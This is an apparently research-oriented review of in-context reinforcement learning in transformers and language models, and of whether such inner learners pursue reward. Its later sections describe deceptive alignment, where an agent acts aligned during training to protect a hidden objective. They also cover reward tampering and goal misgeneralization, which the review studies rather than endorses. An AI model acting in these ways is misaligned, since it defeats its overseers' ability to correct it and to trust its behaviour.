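The algorithm did not emerge when the tasks were too easy. When every task had the same transitions, or described its states in the same way, the learned weights did not match the algorithm. This agrees with the earlier argument that outer training favours a learner only when tasks differ in ways that matter.

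Theory still only partly explains how training produces such weights. For a single layer, Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that weights of a certain form keep that form under further training, but they did not prove that training reaches it. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* restricts the weights to a sparse pattern in advance, so its result about emergence assumes part of what training would have to find. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) brings the theory closer to real transformers by replacing linear attention with softmax attention.

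All of these networks predict reward under a fixed policy, and Wang, Blaser and colleagues found a learning rule inside them. The networks represent value only as a quantity to predict. If rainfall figures replaced the rewards in the input, the same weights would estimate future rainfall.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) constructs weights with which a single attention block performs an *actor-critic* update, which improves a policy as well as estimating values. The critic estimates values by temporal-difference learning. The actor holds the policy, and the update makes an action more likely if it was followed by a positive temporal-difference error and less likely if the error was negative. Repeated updates tend to increase reward.

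However, the training in this case supplied the algorithm. Liang and Lai computed the correct update with an ordinary program and trained the transformer to reproduce it. They proved that weights that start close enough to a correct solution converge to one. In use, the transformer outputs new settings for the policy, and a program around it applies them, gathers more experience and calls the transformer again. The preference for reward is built into the form of the update, and the transformer doesn't use a separate objective or compare possible plans.

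### Reward signals in language models

The networks described so far were small and were trained on the kind of problem they were later tested on. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for the same algorithm in Llama 3 70B, a general language model from Meta, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024). In their main task, the model chose left or right to enter one of two rooms, which gave no reward, and then chose left or right again for a reward. It played 30 episodes per run, the first seven with random actions, and often found the best policy. The 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

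Demircan and colleagues fitted several simple learners to the choices. Q-learning, which applies temporal-difference learning to the value of each action, fitted best, with a score of 2,729 (lower is better). A learner that used only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and one that just repeated earlier choices scored 5,745.

Llama represents each token as 8,192 numbers at every layer, and any one of them may be involved in many unrelated concepts. To separate the concepts, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the 34th of the model's 80 blocks, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of the fitted Q-learner. It jumped when a reward or a room was unexpected, including when the researchers changed the rules partway through a run.

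A correlation of 0.58 would be modest evidence by itself, because it accounts for only about a third of the variation and the researchers had picked the best match from a large number of features. So they set the feature to zero before each choice. The model then earned less reward, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the feature least correlated with the error to zero did not make its choices look less like Q-learning. When the researchers forced the error feature to a strongly negative value, features in later blocks tracked values and errors less well.

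The result also held in a second task, in which Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a 5 by 5 grid. Its predictions were better when the prompt showed the agents' true rewards rather than random ones. Switching off four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made the predictions clearly worse, while switching off control features again made little difference.

These interventions show that the features matter, but not quite that they act as an error signal. Removing almost anything important would make a model play worse. The least correlated feature is also a weak control, since it may have little to do with the task. A sharper test would insert a positive error after an unrewarded choice and check whether the model repeats that choice. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model, that their autoencoders were specific to each task, and that they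 don't know which circuits compute the signal.

The third task has the most bearing on objectives because it contained no reward. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 linked nodes and had to predict the next node. Features again tracked a temporal-difference error, this time about which nodes were likely to come up later. Switching off the feature that tracked this error best reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. (Each node has about four neighbours, so the highest possible accuracy is roughly 25%.) In Llama, this kind of signal seems to serve prediction in general. Since it appears even without rewards, finding it in a task with rewards is not evidence that the model wants them.

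*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a bolder comparison with the brain. It reports a small set of "value neurons" in language models, and "dopamine neurons" that encode the difference between expected and actual reward. Interventions tied the value neurons to reward signals, and these neurons' positions carried over between datasets and models. One proposed use for them is estimating a model's confidence. The names suggest more about motivation than the findings support, because a model can accurately estimate its chance of success without choosing its actions to raise that estimate.

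The clearest causal test from 2026 changes behaviour in both directions. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, gave language models eight earlier outputs for the same input, each with a score, and asked for a new output with a higher one. They began with an existence proof. With suitable weights, linear attention can change the model's internal state h to

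h′ = h + (η/N) Σ_i r_i y_i

where y_i represents output i, r_i is its score and N is the number of outputs. High-scoring outputs pull the state toward themselves more strongly. This resembles REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to their reward. The two are identical only in a simplified model, and only if the scores are measured from their average. With raw scores of 61 and 78, both outputs attract. Subtracting the average gives −8.5 and 8.5, and the worse output now repels.

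In five open models, higher-scoring outputs tended to gain more probability, and the effect vanished when Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the scores. Each model had 7 to 31 attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer) that closely tracked the scores. When the researchers multiplied the output of those heads by 1.5, the link between score and change in probability grew by 15% to 23%. Multiplying by 0.5 weakened it by 31% to 42%. The same changes to random heads shifted the link by less than 5%.

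So the models use these heads to favour outputs that scored well. But they had been prompted to aim for a higher score, and the heads may only be how they find the relevant examples. Asking for a lower score would show whether the same heads then help the models avoid the best outputs. The experiment shows the models following a reward-weighted rule, with the objective given in the prompt.

Even a clear representation of which action is better rewarded may have little influence on a model's choices. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) examines models choosing between two actions in strategic games. In the base version of Qwen2.5, the activations strongly encoded the incentive to pick one action over the other, but the model's choices only weakly reflected it. Shifting activations along the direction that encodes this incentive had a weak effect on the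 choices of the models tested, and only in some cases.

### An algorithm from outside the textbook

Most of these researchers started from a known algorithm and looked for it in the network. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, instead asked what a trained network was doing without assuming a particular algorithm. They trained a three-layer transformer using the Decision-Pretrained Transformer method, giving it records of another agent's exploration. One set of tasks used a 5 by 5 grid with a hidden reward, and the other used mazes that branch like a tree. Every environment had its own random sensory signals, so the network could not recognize a place it had seen in training.

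The network performed almost as well as possible on new grids after seeing a single reward. When the record showed only a roundabout path to the goal, it took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance.

A value-based learner would need to estimate how good its current position is. In the grid, a probe could read such an estimate, but it predicted straight-line distance to the goal more accurately than value based on the possible moves. In the tree mazes, the probe worked only within two or three steps of the reward, so the estimate it read could not guide the whole route.

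A planner would have to retrieve memories of the places between its position and the goal. Fang and Rajan found that the network's choice depended mostly on memories from near the two ends of the route. When they blocked the network from using memories of the places in between for its final decision, it still chose correctly. This contradicts some earlier researchers, who had inferred planning from behaviour alone, including in the two-step experiments of 2016.

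On the grid, the network appears to build a map from the record, find the angle from its position to the goal, and move in that direction. Probes could decode both the position and the angle by the second layer. Blocking memories from near the current position or the goal hurt performance when done in that layer, but not in the first or third, so the network probably computes the angle in the second.

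In the tree mazes, the network learned a different method. The test maze has 127 positions, and taking a left or right branch is correct at only six of them. Those six lie on the route from the root to the reward, and a network that is off this route can usually go back up. While it reads the record, the network seems to mark the memories that lie on the route. When it has to act, it looks up memories of its current position, takes the branch if they are marked, and otherwise goes up. Fang and Rajan tested this by limiting which memories the last layer could use. The network could choose correctly with only the marked memories of its current position, but not with only the unmarked ones.

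The evidence for marking is stronger than a probe alone would give, because it also includes interventions. But it comes from the best of five trained networks, and the network never had to gather its own experience. It's also debatable how far marking is from planning. Marking a route back from the goal does part of a planner's work in advance. But the 2019 definition requires comparing alternatives, which the network never has to do because a tree has only one direct route between any two points. Fang and Rajan accept that other tasks might produce ordinary planning, and researchers have found signs of it in networks that play Sokoban and chess.

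Of the networks described here, this one comes closest to representing a goal. It encodes where the reward is, which changes from one environment to the next, and its actions depend on that information. But outer training put the rule of heading for that location into the weights. Fang and Rajan blocked access to memories but did not change their contents. If someone wrote a false angle into the activations, perhaps with the method that Zhou and colleagues developed for editing continuous quantities, the network might travel efficiently to a square that had never held a reward. That would be much stronger evidence of a goal inside the network than the finding that a probe can read the angle.

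## Whether language models given rewards in the prompt are such learners

Most of the networks described so far were trained on tasks much like the ones they were tested on. General language models have had no such training, yet they often do better on a problem when the prompt contains their earlier attempts and the reward for each. But the reward may not be the cause. A model that tries a problem ten times will sometimes succeed by luck. It may also learn from what it observed, such as a locked door, and ignore the reward. Or a program around the model may use the rewards to choose which attempts go into the prompt, and so do part of the learning. Researchers can test whether the rewards matter by falsifying them and changing nothing else. If the rewards cause the improvement, false ones should stop or reverse it.

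### Two positive results

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had language models sort customers' questions to a bank into 77 categories. After each guess, a program could add to the prompt the question, the guess and whether the guess was right, but it never revealed the correct category. With the best method, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 6.2% to 72.2%.

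That method relied heavily on the program, which kept only the correct guesses and put a random tenth of them in each new prompt. When the program kept every guess and showed as many as would fit, the model did not learn effectively. A prompt with only correct guesses is a list of solved examples, which the model can imitate as in ordinary in-context learning. Monea and colleagues reply that the model still has to find those examples by exploring. That's true, but the reward affects learning through the program's filter, which is outside the network.

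They also found some evidence that the models used the rewards themselves. The models still learned somewhat from a random sample of right and wrong guesses, but improved very little when the researchers removed or inverted the rewards. In a harder version, they replaced the names of 150 categories with meaningless labels. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 27.6%, with the program again keeping only correct guesses. Without rewards, the models did not improve. The questions contained no clues to the right label, so the information had to come from the rewards.

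*Reward Is Enough* omits the filter and includes as many past attempts as will fit in the prompt, each with its rewards. The prompts alternate between asking for something completely different and asking for a higher reward. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Within 50 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems, compared with 49% when the attempts were independent. The rewards were the model's own estimates, after each step, of whether 24 could still be reached. Setting all rewards to zero lowered performance in this game, in creative writing and in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments.

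The same paper includes a test meant to rule out the possibility that the model was only searching its memory. GPT-4.1-mini was given the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording the attempt contains. The score reached 0.59 within 200 attempts, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44. The model could not have memorized these abstracts, so the result suggests it was doing more than searching its memory. But recall doesn't penalize extra words, so longer abstracts could account for part of the rise. The zero-reward comparison also covered only the other three tasks.

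### What happens when the rewards are false

Kwon and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether rewards matter. They studied *direct in-context reinforcement learning*, in which the prompt contains raw past attempts and their rewards, with no summary or reflection. Their main model, Qwen-3.5-9B, made 50 attempts at each of 40 problems from HumanEval+ and 40 from MBPP+, two coding benchmarks on which the reward was the share of automatic tests that the model's program passed. It also made 10 attempts at each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks.

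After every attempt, the experimenters added the attempt to the prompt with a true reward, a random reward, no reward or a flipped one. Flipping replaces a reward r with

r′ = r_max − r + r_min

so a program that passed 90% of its tests appears to have passed 10%. A model that learned from reward would then move toward its worst attempts.

That did not happen. With true rewards, the model clearly beat independent attempts on all three benchmarks, but it did about as well with random rewards or none. With flipped rewards, it did slightly worse on the coding problems but still much better than with independent attempts. The data are consistent with a modest benefit from true rewards. On MBPP+, the model scored 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.042 to 0.098.

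In this design, the rewards can also affect which attempts end up in the prompt. A second experiment therefore fixed the memory at five independent attempts per problem and changed only the rewards. It covered six models and 30 problems from each coding benchmark, or 360 model-problem pairs.

| Result with true rewards | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement over independent attempts | 213 | 59.2% |
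| Improvement, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well | 133 | 36.9% |
| Improvement, and better than with random or flipped rewards | 14 | 3.9% |

The models that gained most from memory were no more sensitive to reward than the others. With memory, GPT-5-mini improved on 23 of the 30 HumanEval+ problems and Llama 3.1 8B improved on 3, but for each model true rewards gave better results on only one problem.

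The figure of 14 is weaker evidence of a small effect than it seems, because the middle row includes ties. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would beat both other kinds by chance in about a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or about 49. The actual number is far lower, so ties were probably common, for example on problems where the model got the same score whatever the rewards. Such problems can't be used to measure how strongly a model responds to reward. The nearly identical learning curves are better evidence that the effect is small.

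### The pull of past attempts

To find out what effect the memory had, Kwon and colleagues put ten earlier attempts at a coding problem in Qwen-3.5-9B's prompt. They then measured how often the model reproduced the program with the lowest reward and the one with the highest.

| What the prompt contained | Reproduced the worst attempt | Reproduced the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
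| Ten attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The rewards improved both numbers. But even when the prompt labeled the worst attempt as the worst, the model was more than three times as likely to repeat it as when the prompt didn't include it.

A finer measure compares the probability of an attempt y when the memory M includes it and when it doesn't:

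Δ = log π(y | M) − log π(y | M without y)

averaged over the tokens of y. For the worst attempt without rewards, Δ was 0.416, so seeing the attempt made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as likely on average. Its true low reward reduced Δ to 0.360, and a false high reward raised it to 0.474. The larger of these two shifts is 0.058, or 14% of 0.416, and this is how Kwon and colleagues arrive at their estimate that reward has about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt.

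That estimate comes from one model and compares a label with no label. Replacing the true label with the opposite one changes Δ by 0.114, or 27% of 0.416. In the table above, showing the best attempt without rewards raised its repetition by only 0.7 percentage points, while adding rewards raised it by 1.2. Reward therefore has a weak but not negligible influence here.

The model was especially poor at avoiding failures. With the true rewards, 30.5% of its outputs copied something in the memory. This fell only to about 27% when the experimenters marked every attempt as a failure. When the model saw no attempts, the figure was 16.3%. Telling the model to try a different direction made almost no difference. Position mattered much more. When the best attempt was moved to the end of the memory, the model repeated it more than 13% of the time, up from 3.0%.

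Corrupting the attempts made little difference. On MBPP+, the average reward was 0.245 when the memory contained the model's own history, and 0.242 when the experimenters broke each program by inserting a random token. It fell to 0.122 when the memory contained attempts at a different problem. In ScienceWorld, shuffling the order of the actions did no harm either. Kwon and colleagues conclude that direct in-context reinforcement learning is a special case of in-context learning, where earlier research had found that examples help even when their labels are random. The process they describe is closer to task location than to trial and error.

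### Why the results differ

None of the six models was trained to learn from rewards in the prompt. The open models had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were mid-range commercial models. Larger models may respond more to reward, and presenting rewards in a different format might also increase the response. In the ScienceWorld prompts, flipping the rewards hurt performance more when they were described in words, from "failure" to "success", than when they were given as numbers.

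The tasks also differ in how much the model can learn only from the reward. A model trained on a lot of code can often improve a bad program whatever score the program received. It can't work out that a lost bank card belongs under "label_1043" unless the prompt provides that information. This difference would explain why rewards were essential in Monea and colleagues' experiments and nearly irrelevant in Kwon and colleagues', although nobody has yet tested the explanation by running both kinds of task with the same model and prompt.

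The two sides disagree directly on only one benchmark, ScienceWorld, and their methods there differed in several ways. *Reward Is Enough* used GPT-4.1 mini, placed rewards next to the individual actions that earned them, and reported the best score so far. Kwon and colleagues used a smaller model, gave one total reward per episode, and reported the score of each attempt. Removing the rewards, as they did in one test, is also a milder change than setting them to zero, because zeros falsely indicate that nothing worked.

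### Is it a hidden policy gradient?

Kaneko and Baldwin make a stronger claim about mechanism, that a model shown scored outputs carries out something like a step of REINFORCE. Some of their evidence conflicts with the results of Kwon and colleagues. When models rewrote a prompt to improve performance on a reading test, ten rounds raised the result by 0.19 if the models could see the scores and by 0.02 if they couldn't. This again fits the idea that rewards matter when the quality of an attempt is hard to judge by reading it, as it is with prompts.

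The result is harder to interpret because the examples ran from the lowest score to the highest. The best output therefore always came last, the position that strongly encouraged copying in the coding experiments. Shuffling the scores doesn't rule out an effect of position, because the preferences of a model that simply favours the last example would still match the true scores and not the shuffled ones. Removing the scores is a better check. Without them, the correlation between an output's score and its gain in probability fell from 0.63 to 0.06, and position can't explain that drop if the examples stayed in the same order.

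Kaneko and Baldwin also compared the probability changes caused by the prompt with those caused by one real REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs. The two sets of changes had a cosine similarity above 0.45 for every model and task (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). This is weak evidence for REINFORCE in particular, because any rule that favours better outputs would give a positive similarity.

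A more specific prediction concerns bad outputs. A below-average output should repel a model that measures rewards from their average, and an output with a reward of zero should have no pull on one that uses raw rewards. Qwen-3.5-9B fitted neither description, since it copied failed programs even when every reward in the prompt was zero. The results fit another of Kaneko and Baldwin's constructions better, in which standard softmax attention changes the model's internal state h to

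h′ = h + Σ_i w_i y_i, with w_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ)

Here y_i is output i, r_i is its reward, and τ controls how sharply attention favours high rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and τ = 1, the failed output still gets 27% of the weight. If both rewards are 0, each output gets half. Even failed examples pull the new output toward them, so this is imitation weighted by reward. The comparison is across different models and tasks, but it suggests that "policy gradient" is too strong a description of what prompted models do.

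Measurements inside a model support this. In Qwen3-32B, *Reward Is Enough* found that attention varied significantly with randomly assigned rewards in 597 of 2,048 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance, so the rewards do affect the model's processing. A prompted model without special training is therefore an in-context learner that responds to reward but, on familiar tasks, mostly imitates what it has seen. It can learn from reward when it has no other source of information, most reliably when a program removes the failures first.

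### Systems that write reflections

Some systems have the model comment on its last attempt and include the comment in the next prompt. In Reflexion, the best-known method of this kind, the model writes down what went wrong and what to change. This could solve the copying problem, because the next prompt need not contain the failed attempt. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the raw programs with such notes, the share of outputs that matched an old attempt fell to about 12%, lower than with no memory.

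A model can avoid its old mistakes without finding a better answer, and the results are mixed. Kwon and colleagues found that reflections worked about as well in ScienceWorld as raw attempts with true rewards. In *Reward Is Enough*, Reflexion solved 44% of the Game of 24 problems, fewer than independent attempts did. Reflexion may fail because a model that can't solve a problem often can't diagnose its mistake either.

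A reflecting system can adapt without weight updates, and part of its learning happens in text that people can read. But these comparisons measure whether the notes are useful, not whether they depend on the reward. For example, a note that a door is locked would be just as useful if the reward were false. Whether reward drives learning in such systems is still an open question.

### Training across attempts

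Outer training can also select directly for improvement from one attempt to the next. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B with a method called LaMer, which gives it up to three attempts at the same problem, with a written reflection after each failure. The training signal for an action in attempt n is

G_n = g_n + Σ_(m>n) γ^(m−n) g_m

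where g_n is the reward still to come in that attempt, g_m is the total for a later attempt m, and γ is usually 0.6. If the first attempt fails but the second succeeds with a reward of 1, the actions in the first still earn credit of 0.6. As in RL², this leaves room for early exploration.

| Qwen3-4B | Minesweeper: 1 attempt | Minesweeper: 3 attempts | Sokoban: 1 attempt | Sokoban: 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
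| Untrained, with reflections | 5.5% | 9.8% | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| Best training on single attempts | 52.0% | 55.1% | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Trained across attempts (LaMer) | 44.1% | 74.4% | 42.4% | 55.9% |

Without training, reflections made little difference compared with plain retries, which solved 8.6% of the Minesweeper boards and 12.9% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts. With training, the LaMer model did worse than its rival on the first Minesweeper attempt but far better by the third, as one would expect of an agent that explores first. The skill carried over to some new tasks. After training on four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulation, the LaMer model succeeded 81.0% of the time at a new kind, cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for a model trained on single attempts.

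Part of this gain may come from variety. Training on single attempts made the model repeat itself, while LaMer preserved more variety, and a varied agent benefits more from extra tries even if it learns nothing between them. Results also depend on what the memory contains. Versions trained with only reflections in memory reached 80.5% on Minesweeper and 56.4% on Sokoban, while versions with only raw attempts reached 69.5% and 34.8%. That Sokoban score is lower than the one from training on single attempts. So raw histories can remain a handicap even after training, although Lin and colleagues got large gains from them. Their 14-billion-parameter model, trained with raw histories and no reflections, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the unseen maze and Mastermind tasks.

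It's less clear that these models learn from the reward in their context. Jiang and colleagues end the trial at the first success, so every earlier attempt in the context is a failure, which the model can infer without a reward. The Minesweeper board also stays the same across attempts, so the model can simply avoid the squares where it hit a mine. The feedback in Mastermind likewise contains much more information than whether the round was a success.

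*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the role of observation especially clear. Its agent crosses a grid with holes by choosing A, B, C or D, but each new environment assigns these letters to the four directions at random. Between tasks in the same environment, the agent writes a note that goes into its next prompt. The note earns almost no reward of its own, so its training signal comes from how well the agent does on later tasks. Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from about 18% to 45% when it solved a task from scratch, and from 28% to 76% on the fourth task in a sequence. The model had learned to find out and record which letter meant which direction. It can work out the mapping from how it moves, even if no reward ever appears in the prompt.

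Training can teach a language model to use rewards in its context. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate, token by token, how likely an attempt is to succeed. Its context could include other attempts at the same problem and their rewards, and its estimates improved as the number of these attempts grew. But this model only evaluates attempts, using rewards as evidence for its predictions, while another model chooses the actions.

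Among these systems, language models trained across attempts are the best candidates for inner learners, because outer training rewarded them for using experience and some of what they learned transfers to new tasks. They still need a test like the one on the 2016 bandit networks, which performed at chance without their reward input. Flipping the rewards in a trained model's context, on a task where its observations don't reveal the answer, would show whether it learns from reward or only from observations.

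## Whose objective the inner learner pursues

A network can learn from reward without having reward as its objective. Similarly, a dieter may use the number on the bathroom scales to decide what to eat, but would gain nothing from scales that always read five kilos low. An inner learner that receives a reward value as input could be pursuing that number, the payoff that outer training used to select its weights, or something else that correlated with both. It could also have no objective that concerns reward.

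### Four candidates

For a network trained by reinforcement, the base objective is usually the expected true return. After training, the network gets information about the true payoff only through its input, so a network that had learned to pursue this objective would have to estimate the payoff from the available evidence. It would stop relying on the reward input if the evidence showed that the input was wrong.

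A network whose objective was the observed reward would instead choose an arm that paid 0 and displayed 1 over an arm that paid 1 and displayed 0. Ordinary training never separates these two objectives, because the network and the training algorithm receive the same number. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example, in which the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp lights ten seconds later. The base objective depends only on the lamp, but a network that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light would both press the button as often as they could. The delay is a clue that the reward depends on the light, because the two arrive together. But outer training selects on behaviour, which is the same in both networks.

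Outer training can also fix a proxy in the weights, meaning a feature that correlated with reward in the training tasks. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always sits at the far right of the level. When they put the coin in the middle, the trained agent typically ignored it and ran to the end. It scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only by bumping into them. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to go for the coin wherever it was.

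Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training might favour a proxy even when the network could represent the base objective, because pursuing a proxy needs less computation when outer training has already found what tends to bring reward. Evolution similarly gave people an aversion to pain, so a child who stubs a toe can avoid doing it again without working out that injuries slightly reduce its chances of having descendants.

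When a network is trained by imitation, its base objective is accurate prediction rather than reward. Algorithm Distillation, for example, scores a transformer only on how well it predicts another agent's next action. If that agent still tries the worse arm one time in ten after finding the better one, the best predictor gives the worse arm a probability of 0.1, even though choosing it loses reward. A network trained this way can look as if it pursues reward because it copies agents that did. In the terms of the 2019 paper, reward may be part of its behavioural objective without being the base objective or a mesa-objective.

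### How the base objective can enter a network

Information about the base objective can reach a network through its weights, which outer training adjusts, or through its input. Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways a mesa-optimizer could come to act on the base objective after long and varied training.

- In *internalization*, outer training adjusts the mesa-objective until it matches the base objective.
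- In *corrigible alignment*, the network learns about the base objective from its input, and its own objective points to whatever that information indicates.
- In *deceptive alignment*, the network also learns about the base objective, but it acts on that knowledge only to protect a different objective of its own.

They expect internalization to need less computation at runtime, since the network doesn't have to look anything up. The other two may need less information in the weights, because the environment supplies part of the description.

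The better arm in a bandit task changes from trial to trial, and without other clues, the network can identify it only from its reward input. The network therefore has to rely on that input, which resembles corrigible alignment.

Hubinger and colleagues count corrigible alignment as robust, but its robustness depends on what the objective points to. If it points to the payoff that the reward input is meant to measure, an incorrect input value leads the network to make a mistake. If it points to the input value itself, the network is misaligned as soon as that value differs from the payoff.

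Deceptive alignment requires much more of an agent. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent on a small grid that is trying to reach corner B, while the base objective rewards reaching corner A. The agent plays five episodes, and training can change its objective only after the first two. If it goes straight to B, it gets there only once before training changes its objective to A, whereas going to A in the first two episodes lets it reach B in the remaining three. To plan this, the agent needs an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, some knowledge of what training selects for, and an expectation that the selection will end. The 2016 bandit networks had little chance to acquire any of these, because their memory reset after each trial and their input contained nothing about how they were trained.

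### Changing the reward after training

Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, proposed an experiment to test which route a network had taken. Researchers would train an agent that sees its previous reward, then feed it a different reward at test time and measure which of the two rewards it pursues. He suggested using a recurrent network or a transformer so that the agent could track its total reward. He also proposed comparing this agent with one that never sees its reward and one that sees the reward for each action in advance.

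A network that had internalized its objective would either keep earning the old reward or do badly on both the old and new rewards. If it had instead learned to model its objective from the input, it would do badly on the old reward and well on the new one. Hubinger was most interested in the conditions that would produce this result.

A two-armed bandit shows what the test measures. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the player doesn't know which is which. The network sees its last reward on a display and follows a simple rule, which is to stay after a reward and switch after none. Its first pull earns 0.5 on average. If that pull was on the better arm, the network stays with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, so its second pull earns

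0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Starting on the worse arm gives the same figure, because the network then switches with probability 0.9. Every later pull also averages 0.82.

Now suppose the experimenter reverses the display, so that it shows 0 for a payoff of 1 and 1 for a payoff of 0. On the better arm, the network now stays with probability 0.1 and switches with probability 0.9, and the second pull earns

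0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The display, however, shows an average of 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, exactly as before.

Another network might ignore the display. Suppose a lamp marked the better arm in every training task, and the network learned to pull the marked arm. It earns 0.9 whether or not the display is accurate.

| Network | Display | True payoff per pull | Displayed reward per pull |
|---|---|---|---|
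| Follows the display | Honest | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Follows the display | Reversed | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Follows the display | Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Follows the lamp | Honest | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Follows the lamp | Reversed | 0.90 | 0.10 |

(The figures for the network that follows the display are for the second pull onward.)

The random display is a useful control. A network that stopped working on unfamiliar input would earn about 0.5. A score of 0.18 is far below chance, which indicates that the network is still choosing competently but the display is leading it to the wrong arm.

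The example also shows how much the result depends on the training tasks. Over the first two pulls, the network that follows the lamp earns 1.8, compared with 1.32 for the one that follows the display. If a reliable lamp is available throughout training, outer training will favour following it, and the network may never learn to use its reward input. A researcher who tested only that network might conclude that learned optimizers internalize their objectives, but would conclude the opposite after training the same architecture without a lamp.

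The reversed display can't identify an imitator either. A transformer that copies a reward-seeking algorithm will do what that algorithm would do with the same history, so it will also choose the arm with the higher displayed reward. The test also wouldn't reliably expose a deceptive network, which might follow the altered reward because it classified the test as part of training.

No published experiment seems to have followed Hubinger's design in full, but some have come close. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson altered the reward prediction error that their 2018 model received, its choices shifted as one would expect if it followed its display. But they designed that simulation to reproduce experiments on dopamine, and didn't compare networks trained with and without the signal. Kwon and colleagues' experiment with flipped rewards also comes close, but nobody had trained those language models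 to learn from rewards in their prompts.

### Pursuing the display or trusting it

Even a clear score of 0.18 on the altered-reward test would not show whether the network pursues the displayed number or the payoff. A network that pursues the displayed number goes to the worse arm because the display shows more reward there. A network that pursues the payoff goes to the same arm and earns the same score, because the display was always accurate in training and the network has no evidence that this has changed.

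Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise form of the distinction. They write the intended reward and the observed reward at time t as

R*_t = R(S_t; Θ*) and R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the world, Θ* stands for the reward function that the designers want, and Θ_t for the one that the system is actually running. In their running example, the agent earns reward for each diamond in a goal area and loses reward for each rock. An agent that maximizes R_t can push diamonds into the area, but it might also alter the program that computes the reward, or feed that program false information about where things are. They call these last two *reward tampering*.

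Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that optimizes its observed reward and ask what it would have reason to do. They place their analysis under outer alignment, so it doesn't settle whether a trained network is such an agent. But one of their results suggests a way to test this. If a quantity can affect an agent's objective only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that quantity is to make it more informative. For a network that pursues the payoff, the display is such a quantity, because changing it affects the payoff only if the network then chooses differently. Such a network should therefore have reason to repair a faulty display, while a network that pursues the display would have no reason to repair one stuck at a high number.

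A further trial could use this difference by giving the network the same two arms and ten turns, with the display stuck at 1. The network can spend one turn repairing the display, which leaves nine pulls. The first earns 0.5 and the other eight earn 0.82 each, for a total of 7.06. If it doesn't repair the display, it can't tell the arms apart and earns 5. A second version starts with the display stuck at 0.

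| Choice | Total true payoff | Total displayed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the display stuck at 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Leave the display stuck at 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Repair it, then play | 7.06 | 7.06 |

A network that pursues the payoff should make the repair in both versions, while one that pursues the display should make it only in the second, where the display is stuck at 0. Since both kinds of network should make the repair in the second version, that version shows whether a network has learned what a repair does.

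The trial would be hard to run properly because the network has to detect that the display is stuck, but outer training must not teach it how to respond. If the training tasks included stuck reward displays, and the true payoff determined the weight updates, training would reinforce repairs directly and the test would only measure that habit. Researchers could instead teach the network about faulty instruments in tasks where the instrument has nothing to do with reward, such as reading a thermometer, and introduce a faulty reward display only in the test. A language model trained across attempts might be able to transfer knowledge in this way, though the small bandit networks of 2016 could not.

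### Does training make reward the target?

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning tends to produce networks that pursue reward. The best-known argument comes from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. The agent need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it. A network that left its display stuck at 1 would be making this choice.

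Turner argues that a reward during training strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose a robot puts some trash in a bin and a person presses a button that delivers a reward. The training algorithm then strengthens computations such as "if there is trash in view, pick it up." If the robot wasn't choosing its actions in order to get the button pressed, the update has no such motive to strengthen. The robot may later learn what the button does, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button. A robot committed to putting trash away would even have a reason not to press it, because the resulting updates could make it care about the button instead.

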